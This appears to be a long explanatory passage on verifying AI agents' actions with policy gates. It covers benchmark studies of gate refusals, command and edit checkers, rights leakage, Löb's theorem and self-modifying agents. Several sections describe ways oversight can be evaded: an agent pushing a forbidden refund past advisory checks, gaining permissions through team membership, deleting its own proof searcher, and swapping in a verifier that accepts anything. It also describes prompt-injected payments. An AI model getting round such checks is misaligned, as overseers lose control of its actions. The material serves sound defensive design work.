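Feedback helped agents recover from refusals, but recovery was still rare. Agents later met the missing requirement and completed 48 of 526 refused actions (9.1%) with feedback, compared with 34 of 620 (5.5%) without it. Many of the other refused actions should not have succeeded, because the policy forbade them or the agent had already done them. A better recovery rate would count only refusals that the agent could legitimately fix.

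Lean can also search for a correction by trying up to 32 changes to the call's inputs, in order of preference, and returning the first one it can prove the policy allows. If the shop's gate refused Ines 60, such a search could propose 50.

Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded refusals. Of 1,613 refusals under the policy, 252 were due to the call's inputs. The search found a proved correction for 88 of these (35%), in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Most of the corrections were simple, with 64 sending a refund to the original payment method and 18 paying for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

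The proof shows that the policy allows the new call, but not that the customer wants it. Ines might accept 50, or she might prefer to ask a manager for the full 60. So whoever sets up the search has to specify which changes preserve the customer's intention. The agents never saw these corrections, so the experiment can't show whether seeing them would have helped. In 22 cases the agent later made the corrected call on its own, and it completed 16 of those tasks.

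Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard only with Qwen models, English-language tasks and simulated customers. As with any gate, its guarantee depends on accurate facts and a binding verdict.

### When refusals raise task success

A gate can also help an agent finish its task by blocking a forbidden action that would have spoiled the task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this effect in τ²-bench's airline tasks, where the tools accept many calls that the policy forbids. For instance, if the agent cancels a non-refundable booking, the tool reports success instead of an error. They found that 78% of failures were of this silent kind.

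The four checks are written in ordinary code. One allows only eligible cancellations, one checks baggage changes, one prevents changes to the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to read a record before changing it. If a check crashes, the original call runs, so the design is fail-open.

In 250 runs with GPT-4o mini, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a repeat with 750 new runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Successful runs rose by 31 in the first test, and 25 of that increase came from the 26 tasks where a check stopped at least one call. Refusing is the right outcome in some airline tasks, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that more customers got what they asked for.

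The researchers also compared each stopped call with a reference solution to find out whether the refusal was right. This audit included a fifth check that wasn't in the final set:

| Check | Calls stopped | Correctly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible cancellations | 161 | 161 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Basic-economy rules | 18 | 15 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

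Of the 320 refusals, 63 (20%) were wrong, and 40 of these came from the baggage check. That check is deterministic, but nearly all of its refusals were wrong. The cancellation check was the only one whose removal lowered task success.

A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once. They used the same 50 tasks to write the checks and to test them, and they did not test whether a stronger reminder of the rules would have worked as well. They also warn against selecting favourable examples, because the improvement was 30 points instead of 12 on eight tasks chosen for containing this kind of failure.

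#### Finding bad refusals before deployment

The shop can find many wrong refusals by replaying old conversations through a new rule. Yu and colleagues do this for each pair of rule and tool, using runs in which the unguarded agent completed its task. In one telecom policy, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before asking for payment. Their compiler turned this into a ban on asking for payment while a bill is overdue. In the replay, the ban would have stopped 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs, so the researchers could catch the mistake before using the rule.

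A correct rule can also fail because it lacks information. Im tested gates that asked a model to check a summary of the evidence before each change. In the episodes Im traced, the summary left out the order's status and the customer's authentication, so the gates refused valid requests. The gates also didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes.

Even an accurate rule can be so strict that it blocks useful work. On the workplace-chat tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Yu and colleagues repaired a rule that had failed to check where messages were going. The number of attacks that ran fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. The repaired rule accepted only destinations that the user had named, and much of the ordinary work involved destinations that the agent found by reading. Sondera's rules for medical records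 similarly reduced useful work.

### Checks on commands and edits

Some agent mistakes break no policy, such as writing a command with an option that doesn't exist or editing the wrong part of a file. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested quick checks for both that don't use a language model.

The first test had 9,930 shell commands, four in five of them deliberately invalid. The checker confirms that the command's grammar is correct, that the program exists and that its help text lists the options used. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The checks for grammar and missing programs caught half of the invalid commands. Every false alarm came from the option check, because the checker had missed some options when it read the help text. When it ignored one ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it still caught as many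 invalid commands. The median delay was 2.55 milliseconds.

An agent's real commands probably contain far fewer errors. If 50 of 1,000 commands were invalid, the original checker would catch about 48 and also flag 95 valid ones, so about two out of three alarms would be false. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only for bad grammar or a missing program, and warning about a suspicious option.

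The second test had 640 edits to Python files. An edit that identifies the text to replace by line number, such as lines 40 to 52, overwrites the wrong lines without an error if someone has since added a line near the top. After a shift of one line, such edits corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that quote the text they replace fail safely when the quotation doesn't match exactly. A stricter program that rejects ambiguous matches made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but on altered files it applied about half of the edits, whereas looser matching applied 98%.

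These checks show whether an action will work as written, not whether it is allowed, so a correctly written command to delete the customer database would pass. Althoubi tested the checks on invented errors and assumed that the agent isn't trying to cheat. The tests included only 42 commands and nine edits from a real model, all of them valid, so the results don't show how much the checks would help an agent doing real work.

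### When a model answers some of the questions

JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), combines code with a model's judgement. Code checks facts such as dates and amounts. A second model, Kev, answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the change, and returns a probability for each answer. JevAct counts the answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is at most 5%.

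If a check fails, the agent gets feedback and can try again, up to twice for a change to the database. After that, its next attempt runs unchecked. JevAct's checks are therefore only advisory, and an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden refund will eventually get it through. AgentGuardUtil, the in-car program, has a similar weakness.

All eight models improved on the telecom tasks. The share of tasks they completed in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 points. The main addition for these tasks was a check that the agent hadn't given up before trying the required steps. Results on the airline tasks were mixed.

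The researchers also tested the parts separately, with one airline run per task and GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Version | Task success |
|---|---|
| No checks | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and Kev's questions | 72.0% |
| Every change sent back once, whatever its content | 50.0% |

In the last row, a placebo, a second chance alone didn't help GPT-4.1. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending back every change, or a random selection of them, helped as much as the full system did, so there is no evidence that the content of the checks mattered for that agent.

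Many wrong calls still get through. The researchers labelled 260 recorded airline calls and found 101 wrong. Of these, 42 failed none of the questions, because the questions cover the policy but not everything the customer asked for. Kev confidently caught 32 of the 101, with two false alarms. The telecom improvement also disappeared when a different model played the customers, so one set of simulated conversations is weak evidence about how real customers will behave.

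Kev took 2.72 seconds per request on the researchers' hardware. Yu and colleagues' compiled rules take microseconds. The team also rebuilt an earlier system that asks a language model about every change, and the average simulation took 74% longer with it. The difference hardly matters for one refund, but it could matter for an agent that makes hundreds of changes an hour.

### Comparing the experiments

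Across the studies, a gate helps most where the tools accept forbidden calls. τ²-bench's retail tools already reject many of them. Im found that, without gates, forbidden changes occurred in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail episodes. LeanGuard with feedback raised airline success by 2.4 points and lowered retail success by 7.9 points. Reddy and colleagues also measured a 4.7-point loss in retail, though it could be due to chance, and a mistake in their code explains much of it.

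Their headline figures can't be ranked, even when they come from the same benchmark:

| Study | What counts as a violation or error | Rate without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues | Episodes where an executed call breaks the Lean rules, leaving out consent | 2.0% |
| Im | Episodes with a change where the task called for none | 11.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | Airline calls that change data and break the policy, including consent | 66.3% |
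| Althoubi | Shell commands made invalid for the test | 80% by design |

The studies also use different models. Reddy and colleagues and *Think Before You Act* mainly report task success, so they can't be placed on this scale.

None of these experiments tested an agent that was itself trying to defeat the gate. Sankar and colleagues and Yu and colleagues tested agents under attack from other people's instructions. In Yu and colleagues' banking test, no payment reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent an injected payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed. Reddy and colleagues' tasks include a customer who lies to get a cancellation. Their checks blocked the cancellation in all 16 runs, because the code relies on the booking record rather than the customer's claims. Althoubi assumed no attacker, and *Think Before You Act* reports no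 test with one.

### Judging a supplier's claims

Suppose a supplier offers the shop a gate with "zero violations in 10,000 refunds". The shop can evaluate the claim in seven steps:

1. Ask who decided what counted as a violation. If the gate's own rules decided, the zero only shows that the software ran as designed.
2. Get the number of forbidden and permitted actions that ran, with and without the gate, on the same tasks. A percentage can improve because the agent stopped working.
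3. Separate tasks that require an action from tasks that require a refusal, and set aside any that the policy makes impossible.
4. Read a sample of refusals for each rule. An average across all rules could hide one like the baggage check.
5. Ask for results by type of work, over repeated runs, on tasks that the rule writers had not seen.
6. Compare the gate with one that sends back calls at random, equally often. If both help equally, the rules may not be the reason.
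7. Ask who tried to defeat the gate, and whether they knew its rules.

The shop should also have people who didn't write the rules compare a random sample of completed cases with the handbook. If they find no violations in *n* independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean cases, that is 1%, or up to ten bad cases a day if the shop handles 1,000 requests daily.

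## Agents that change their rules or reason about their own proofs

So far, the rule base has stayed the same while the agent worked. But shops revise their rules, and an agent may be able to grant permissions, rewrite its own program or build another agent.

### Shortening the return period

Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 on 20 March. The courier delivered order 17 on 3 March, so on 21 March, day 18, Ines is too late to return her kettle under the new rule, although she bought it under the old one.

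The shop can gate amendments as it does other consequential actions. The gate might require one manager to propose the new text, another to approve it, and the shop's test cases to pass. The agent can draft the text, but nothing it signs should count as approval. The rule about amendments needs the most protection, because anyone who can change it can change all the others.

Each version of the rule base needs a number and a start date, and each derivation should record the version it used. An auditor can then check a March refund against the rules for March. To keep its promise to earlier customers, the shop can include both periods in the new version:

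```
period(O, 30) ← ordered(O, T), T < 20 March
period(O, 14) ← ordered(O, T), T ≥ 20 March
in_time(O)    ← days_since_delivery(O, D), period(O, P), D ≤ P
```

Ines ordered before 20 March, so her limit is 30 days and she is still in time.

The gate may also have issued approvals that the payment tool hasn't used yet. If the shop removes or narrows a rule, the gate can find the approvals whose derivations cite it and recheck only those. If the shop adds a prohibition, the gate has to recheck every unused approval, because no old derivation cites the new rule.

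Permissions that people pass on are harder to withdraw. Suppose the head of support lets Ben approve refunds, Ben lets Carla do the same, and the head of support then withdraws Ben's permission. Under the Datalog delegation rules, Carla loses her authority at the next check unless she also has it through another chain of delegation, because the engine recomputes the chain at each check. If the shop instead stores permissions as table entries, deleting Ben's entry leaves Carla's in place.

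### Whether a right can ever leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied such tables in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their access matrix has a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (a file or another subject). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. The matrix can be changed by a fixed list of commands, which can't contain loops. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a few basic operations, such as adding a right or creating a subject.

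Suppose the shop has three commands. Anyone can create a team and become its owner, an owner can add members, and a manager can give a team the right to approve refunds, which all its members then share. The agent creates a team to sort incoming emails and adds itself. Months later, a manager gives the team the right to approve refunds so that a colleague in the team can help with a backlog. The agent can now approve refunds too, although each step was permitted and easy to check.

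A command leaks a right if it puts the right into a cell that didn't have it. Harrison and colleagues note that it's easy to check whether a given command leaks a given right from the current matrix. Their safety question is whether any sequence of commands could lead to a leak. To make the question useful, the shop first has to leave the people it trusts out of the analysis, since any system with a manager who can grant the right would otherwise count as "unsafe".

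They prove that no algorithm can answer this question for every system, by making the matrix imitate a Turing machine. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a current state. In the matrix:

- each tape cell is a subject that "owns" the next one
- a right that a subject has over itself stands for the symbol in its cell
- another such right marks the position of the head and the machine's state
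- each command tests for a state and a symbol, then replaces them as the machine would
- if the head moves past the last cell, the command creates a new subject.

The right that represents the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it does. Whether a right leaks can be undecidable even for a single fixed set of commands, if the starting matrix can vary.

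Some restrictions on commands make safety decidable. If commands can't create anything, deciding safety is PSPACE-complete. If each command performs only one basic operation, deciding whether a leak is possible is NP-complete, though few useful systems are that simple. Safety remains undecidable if only deletions are banned, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose safety is decidable in linear time, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*.

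Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper. One was the assumption that deletions can't matter when each command performs one operation, which is wrong because deleting a right and adding it back counts as a leak under the 1976 definition. They repaired the proof, and the main undecidability result stands. It also holds if a leak means a right appears where it was absent at the start, which they think is probably what Harrison and colleagues intended.

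The result doesn't prevent a shop from proving that its own system is safe. In one of Tripunitara and Li's examples, the only command that grants the right to read a file requires the person granting it to have that right already. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can get it. Similarly, the shop's only command for granting the right to approve refunds could require the recipient to be on the staff register, with no command that lets the agent edit the register.

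A gate could require the agent to prove that a proposed grant will never lead to a leak. But Harrison and colleagues point out that proofs of safety are probably not always short, even when each command performs only one operation. A leak does have a short proof, the list of commands that causes it.

### Löb's theorem

An agent that can build another agent has to know that the new agent will act safely, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what the first agent can prove about this.

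Let T be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. T can describe its own proofs, because a program can encode any text as a number. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the arithmetical statement that T has a proof of φ. Löb's theorem, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, state it, is:

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

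The theorem shows that a consistent T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for each statement φ that it already proves.

The proof uses three properties of T:

- (a) If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- (b) T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- (c) T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

It also uses Kurt Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. For any φ, the method gives a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In words, ψ means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Now suppose that T ⊢ (□φ → φ). T then proves each of these lines:

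1. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) (from the definition of ψ, by a and b)
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) (from 1, by b)
3. □ψ → □φ (from 2, by c)
4. □ψ → φ (from 3 and the supposition)
5. ψ (from 4 and the definition of ψ)
6. □ψ (from 5, by a)
7. φ (from 4 and 6)

If φ is a contradiction, then □φ → φ means that T has no proof of a contradiction, that is, T is consistent. So if T proves that it is consistent, it also proves a contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

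### Why an agent can't approve its equal

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it can build successors that share its important properties and can build such successors themselves.

Suppose agent A takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. A wants to build B, which is faster but follows the same rule. A can't check B's future actions one by one, so it needs a general proof that for every action *b*:

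B does *b* → safe(*b*)

B's design gives A something slightly different:

B does *b* → □safe(*b*)

To get from the second formula to the first, A needs □safe(*b*) → safe(*b*). By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if it also proves safe(*b*). To approve B this way, A would therefore need T to prove that every possible action is safe, including paying 10,000 on order 17. T's proofs of safety would then no longer distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

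Any defect in B is also in A. An engineer who believes that T proves only true statements would approve both, but T can't prove this about itself. A could approve a B limited to actions A had already checked, but then A would have done most of B's work.

The difficulty is greatest when the successor is more intelligent than the agent. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's every move would already be as smart as the successor, so the agent has to rely on general arguments like the one that fails here. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call an agent's reasoning about smarter future versions of itself "Vingean reflection". *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces their work on making this reasoning reliable.

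A can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last agent can't approve a successor as strong as itself. Each generation can prove less than the one before, but this doesn't matter for a refund, because even T₀ can prove that 70 is at most 80.

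### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed two constructions that avoid the descent. In both, each agent in an infinite sequence can justify the next without falling below a chosen strength. One construction uses an unknown number κ. An agent proves only that its successor's conclusions hold with κ − 1 in place of κ. The system stays the same, but the guarantee weakens slightly at each step, so it covers an unspecified number of steps, not an unlimited future.

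Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, added an assumption to obtain the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL, a family of proof assistants for higher-order logic. They used HOL to construct a model of HOL, meaning a mathematical structure in which all of HOL's axioms are true. Everything HOL proves is true in that model, and they showed how to ensure that φ has the same meaning inside the model and outside it. A proof that φ is provable therefore yields φ.

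Fallenstein and Kumar had to assume that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite set so big that the usual axioms can't prove it exists. By Löb's theorem, HOL could not justify the principle for every φ without some such assumption. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) notes that this assumption is simpler than the one Kumar needed in earlier work. To support agents that replace themselves repeatedly, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. Most set theorists would probably accept these assumptions, but the agent still has to accept them without proof.

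Another approach is to weaken the logic so that Löb's proof fails. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referring sentences. For example, many logics of knowledge include the axiom "if the agent knows φ, then φ is true" for every φ. If □ means "the agent knows" and properties (a) to (c) hold, Löb's argument derives every statement from this axiom. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency by giving up some principle that the standard logics allow. It argues that they still describe human-like knowledge and belief.

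*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, suggests forbidding the second agent to act and using it only as a theorem-proving assistant. The first agent would act on the second agent's proofs only after checking them, so it would no longer need to trust all of the second agent's future conclusions. This is very close to proof-carrying design. For an agent that modifies itself, the suggestion could mean making some parts of its program off limits.

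Another alternative is to use probability and require only that the agent have high confidence in its successor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether proof has much advantage over statistics in this setting. An agent reasoning about the outside world has to start from arbitrary assumed probabilities, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions.

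Whichever method a designer chooses has to apply to the whole agent. Demski points out in *Understanding Trust* that a desirable property seldom tiles by itself. Suppose A checks only that B never makes an unsafe payment itself. B could pass and then build C without checking C at all. The argument that A's successors are safe also depends on how B chooses its own successors, so B's way of choosing them has to tile too.

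### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines*, by Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program acts in the world by some ordinary method while another searches for proofs. The program's axioms describe the hardware, the whole original program (including the proof searcher), whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes.

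The searcher systematically tries pairs of a proof and a new program. It switches to a new program once it proves that switching now gives higher expected utility than continuing to search. Because the proof accounts for better rewrites that might turn up later, Schmidhuber concludes that every such switch is globally optimal. This holds only relative to the axioms, so if they wrongly imply that customers never return faulty kettles, the machine can prove that a bad rewrite is optimal.

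*2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) adds that a rewrite may destroy the proof searcher. Suppose the machine has an hour of work left and uses half its computing time to search for proofs. If it can prove that continuing the search would gain less than using that time for work, it should delete the searcher. After that, nothing in the machine requires proof. A gate outside the agent stays in place even if removing it seems useful to the agent.

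The Löbian obstacle can also affect a Gödel machine. If the new program keeps a proof searcher of the same strength, the program's value depends on later rewrites, and the machine may be unable to prove that those rewrites will be good. *Gödel Machines* claims a speedup only where the faster program's benefit is provable.

Present-day systems that improve their own code rely on tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own programs and keep a family tree of the versions. Earlier systems built on the versions that scored best on coding tests, assuming these would have the best descendants. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score often doesn't match its potential for self-improvement, so they judge a version by how its descendants perform. This is more practical than waiting for a proof, but good results from past descendants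 don't guarantee that the next one will be safe.

### Five pounds or ten

Proofs can also mislead an agent about its own choices. Suppose an agent can take a five-pound or a ten-pound note. Let A be the amount its program chooses and U the amount it receives, so U always equals A. The agent knows its own program and uses T to work out what follows from each choice.

A simple version of the agent searches all proofs up to a certain length for a proof of this statement, S:

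(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

If it finds one, it takes the five, because five is better than nothing. Otherwise it takes the ten. No proof of S should exist, since the second half looks plainly wrong. But T can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S within the length limit.
2. The agent finds it and takes the five, so A = 5 and U = 5.
3. The first half of S is then true.
4. The second half is also true, because A = 10 is false, and in classical logic an if–then statement with a false condition is true.
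5. So S is true.

This shows that T ⊢ (□S → S), where □S means that a sufficiently short proof of S exists. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then gives a proof of S. If the agent's limit is high enough, it finds that proof and takes the five.

The proof is correct, and S is true. Researchers call the proof "spurious" because its claim that the ten is worth nothing is only vacuously true, since the agent never takes the ten. A more careful agent would also look for a proof of A = 10 → U = 10, which is very short in this example. An agent that acts on the first complete comparison it finds can do well or badly depending on the order of its search.

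One remedy is for the agent to defy any proof about what it will do. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that an agent that goes along with such proofs is vulnerable to spurious ones, while an agent willing to defy them faces the "troll bridge" problem.

In that problem, a troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it because the agent's logic is inconsistent. Suppose the logic proved that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent would then cross only if the logic also proved something that contradicts this, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion would therefore make that claim true. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves the claim, so the agent refuses to cross a safe bridge.

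#### Treating the action as an input

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast agents like these with the traditional model of a rational agent, which is separate from its environment, knows how each action affects that environment, and never has to reason about itself. Real agents are part of the world they reason about.

A gate can keep to the traditional model. For the two notes, it would define a function that gives the payout for each input:

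payout(5) = 5 and payout(10) = 10

If T is consistent, no proof in T can show that payout(10) = 0, because the function has a value at 10 whether or not anyone takes the ten. The troublesome statement was about A, the result of the agent's own program. The gate's statement doesn't mention that program, so a proof about what the agent will do doesn't affect it.

The obligation in proof-carrying contracts uses tool models that describe what may happen if a tool runs with a given input, not what happens if the agent decides on that input. For a refund of 40 on order 17, the gate checks whether 30 + 40 is at most 80, and the result is the same for every agent.

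This protects the gate's verdict but not the agent's judgement. If the rules permit taking either note, the gate will let the agent take the five even if its reason is spurious.

### Modal agents

Löb's theorem helps in some settings. Barasz and colleagues studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In their version, the players are programs that can read each other's source code.

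*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an agent cooperating only with exact copies of itself will not cooperate with a copy whose code differs by even a comment.

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot plays itself, a proof that it cooperates would make it cooperate. Peano arithmetic therefore proves □φ → φ, where φ is "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" and □φ means that φ is provable. By Löb's theorem, it also proves φ, so FairBot cooperates with itself. Two versions of FairBot written in different programming languages also cooperate with each other. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

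FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, even though FairBot could exploit it. PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can also prove, using the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot.

#### Calculating what they do

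These programs are modal agents, meaning that their actions depend only on which statements are provable about what their opponent does against them and against certain simpler agents. Each one corresponds to a formula in provability logic, the logic of □. Provability in this logic is decidable, unlike provability in Peano arithmetic, so a program can compute the outcome of any match between modal agents without searching for proofs.

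The calculation uses a series of levels, starting at 0. At each level, □φ is true if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so □φ is always true there. The values eventually stop changing, and the final value is what the agent does. In the table, ⊥ is a statement that is always false:

| Agent and opponent | Agent cooperates if | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
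|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against itself | □(it cooperates) | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

Two of the researchers wrote a program that checked the paper's results in this way.

#### What the restriction excludes

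A modal agent can respond to what its opponent provably does, but not to how the opponent's code is written. The agent that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is therefore not modal, because it treats two programs with identical behaviour differently. A modal agent also cannot use a rule about all agents, such as "cooperate with anyone whom no agent can exploit". Barasz and colleagues leave agents with such rules, and agents that use probabilities, as open problems.

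Even among modal agents, none is best against every opponent. For any two that behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. PrudentBot needs something like its check against DefectBot, because a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it will cooperate with CooperateBot if it cooperates with FairBot.

The calculation is useful for studying simple agents that reason about each other, but it can't predict what a shop's agent will do, because nobody can describe a language model with a short formula about provability and companies seldom show each other their code. Barasz and colleagues say their theorems show only that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

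### Letting an agent replace the verifier

A fixed verifier outside the agent avoids the Löbian obstacle because it never has to prove that its own logic is sound; the people who install it assume that it is. If agent A builds agent B, the verifier doesn't need to approve B as a whole, since each of B's actions still needs a proof that passes the same check. The five-and-ten problem can't affect the verdict if the obligation treats the action as an input. The Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman result can still matter if the agent's permitted actions include creating teams or granting rights, because a fixed verifier may then approve every step of a leak.

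Suppose the shop also lets the agent replace the verifier, perhaps because a new program would check proofs faster. If the current verifier demands a proof that everything the new one accepts is safe, and both use T, the Löbian obstacle returns. The current verifier can ask for less. Write old(*x*) and new(*x*) for "the old (or new) verifier accepts request *x*", where a request includes both the action and its justification. The agent then has to prove:

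for every *x*: new(*x*) → old(*x*)

This compares two programs and doesn't mention truth or safety, so the obstacle doesn't apply. The new verifier may be faster or stricter, but it can't accept anything the old one would refuse. A fix for a soundness bug could pass this test, because it makes the verifier refuse proofs it used to accept. The proof could still be very hard to produce for a program as large as Lean's kernel.

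The test excludes any verifier that accepts more than the old one. Some of these would be safe, and the old verifier could admit them on a separate proof of safety if they used a weaker logic than its own. For example, a small Datalog checker can be proved sound in Lean, as LeanGuard's evaluator was. But a verifier that uses T can't rely on such a proof to justify a new verifier that uses T or anything stronger, so people have to make that decision and accept the new assumptions.

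The comparison also has to include requests to replace the verifier again. Otherwise the agent could install a program that treats every refund as before but accepts any replacement, and then install one that pays Ines 10,000.
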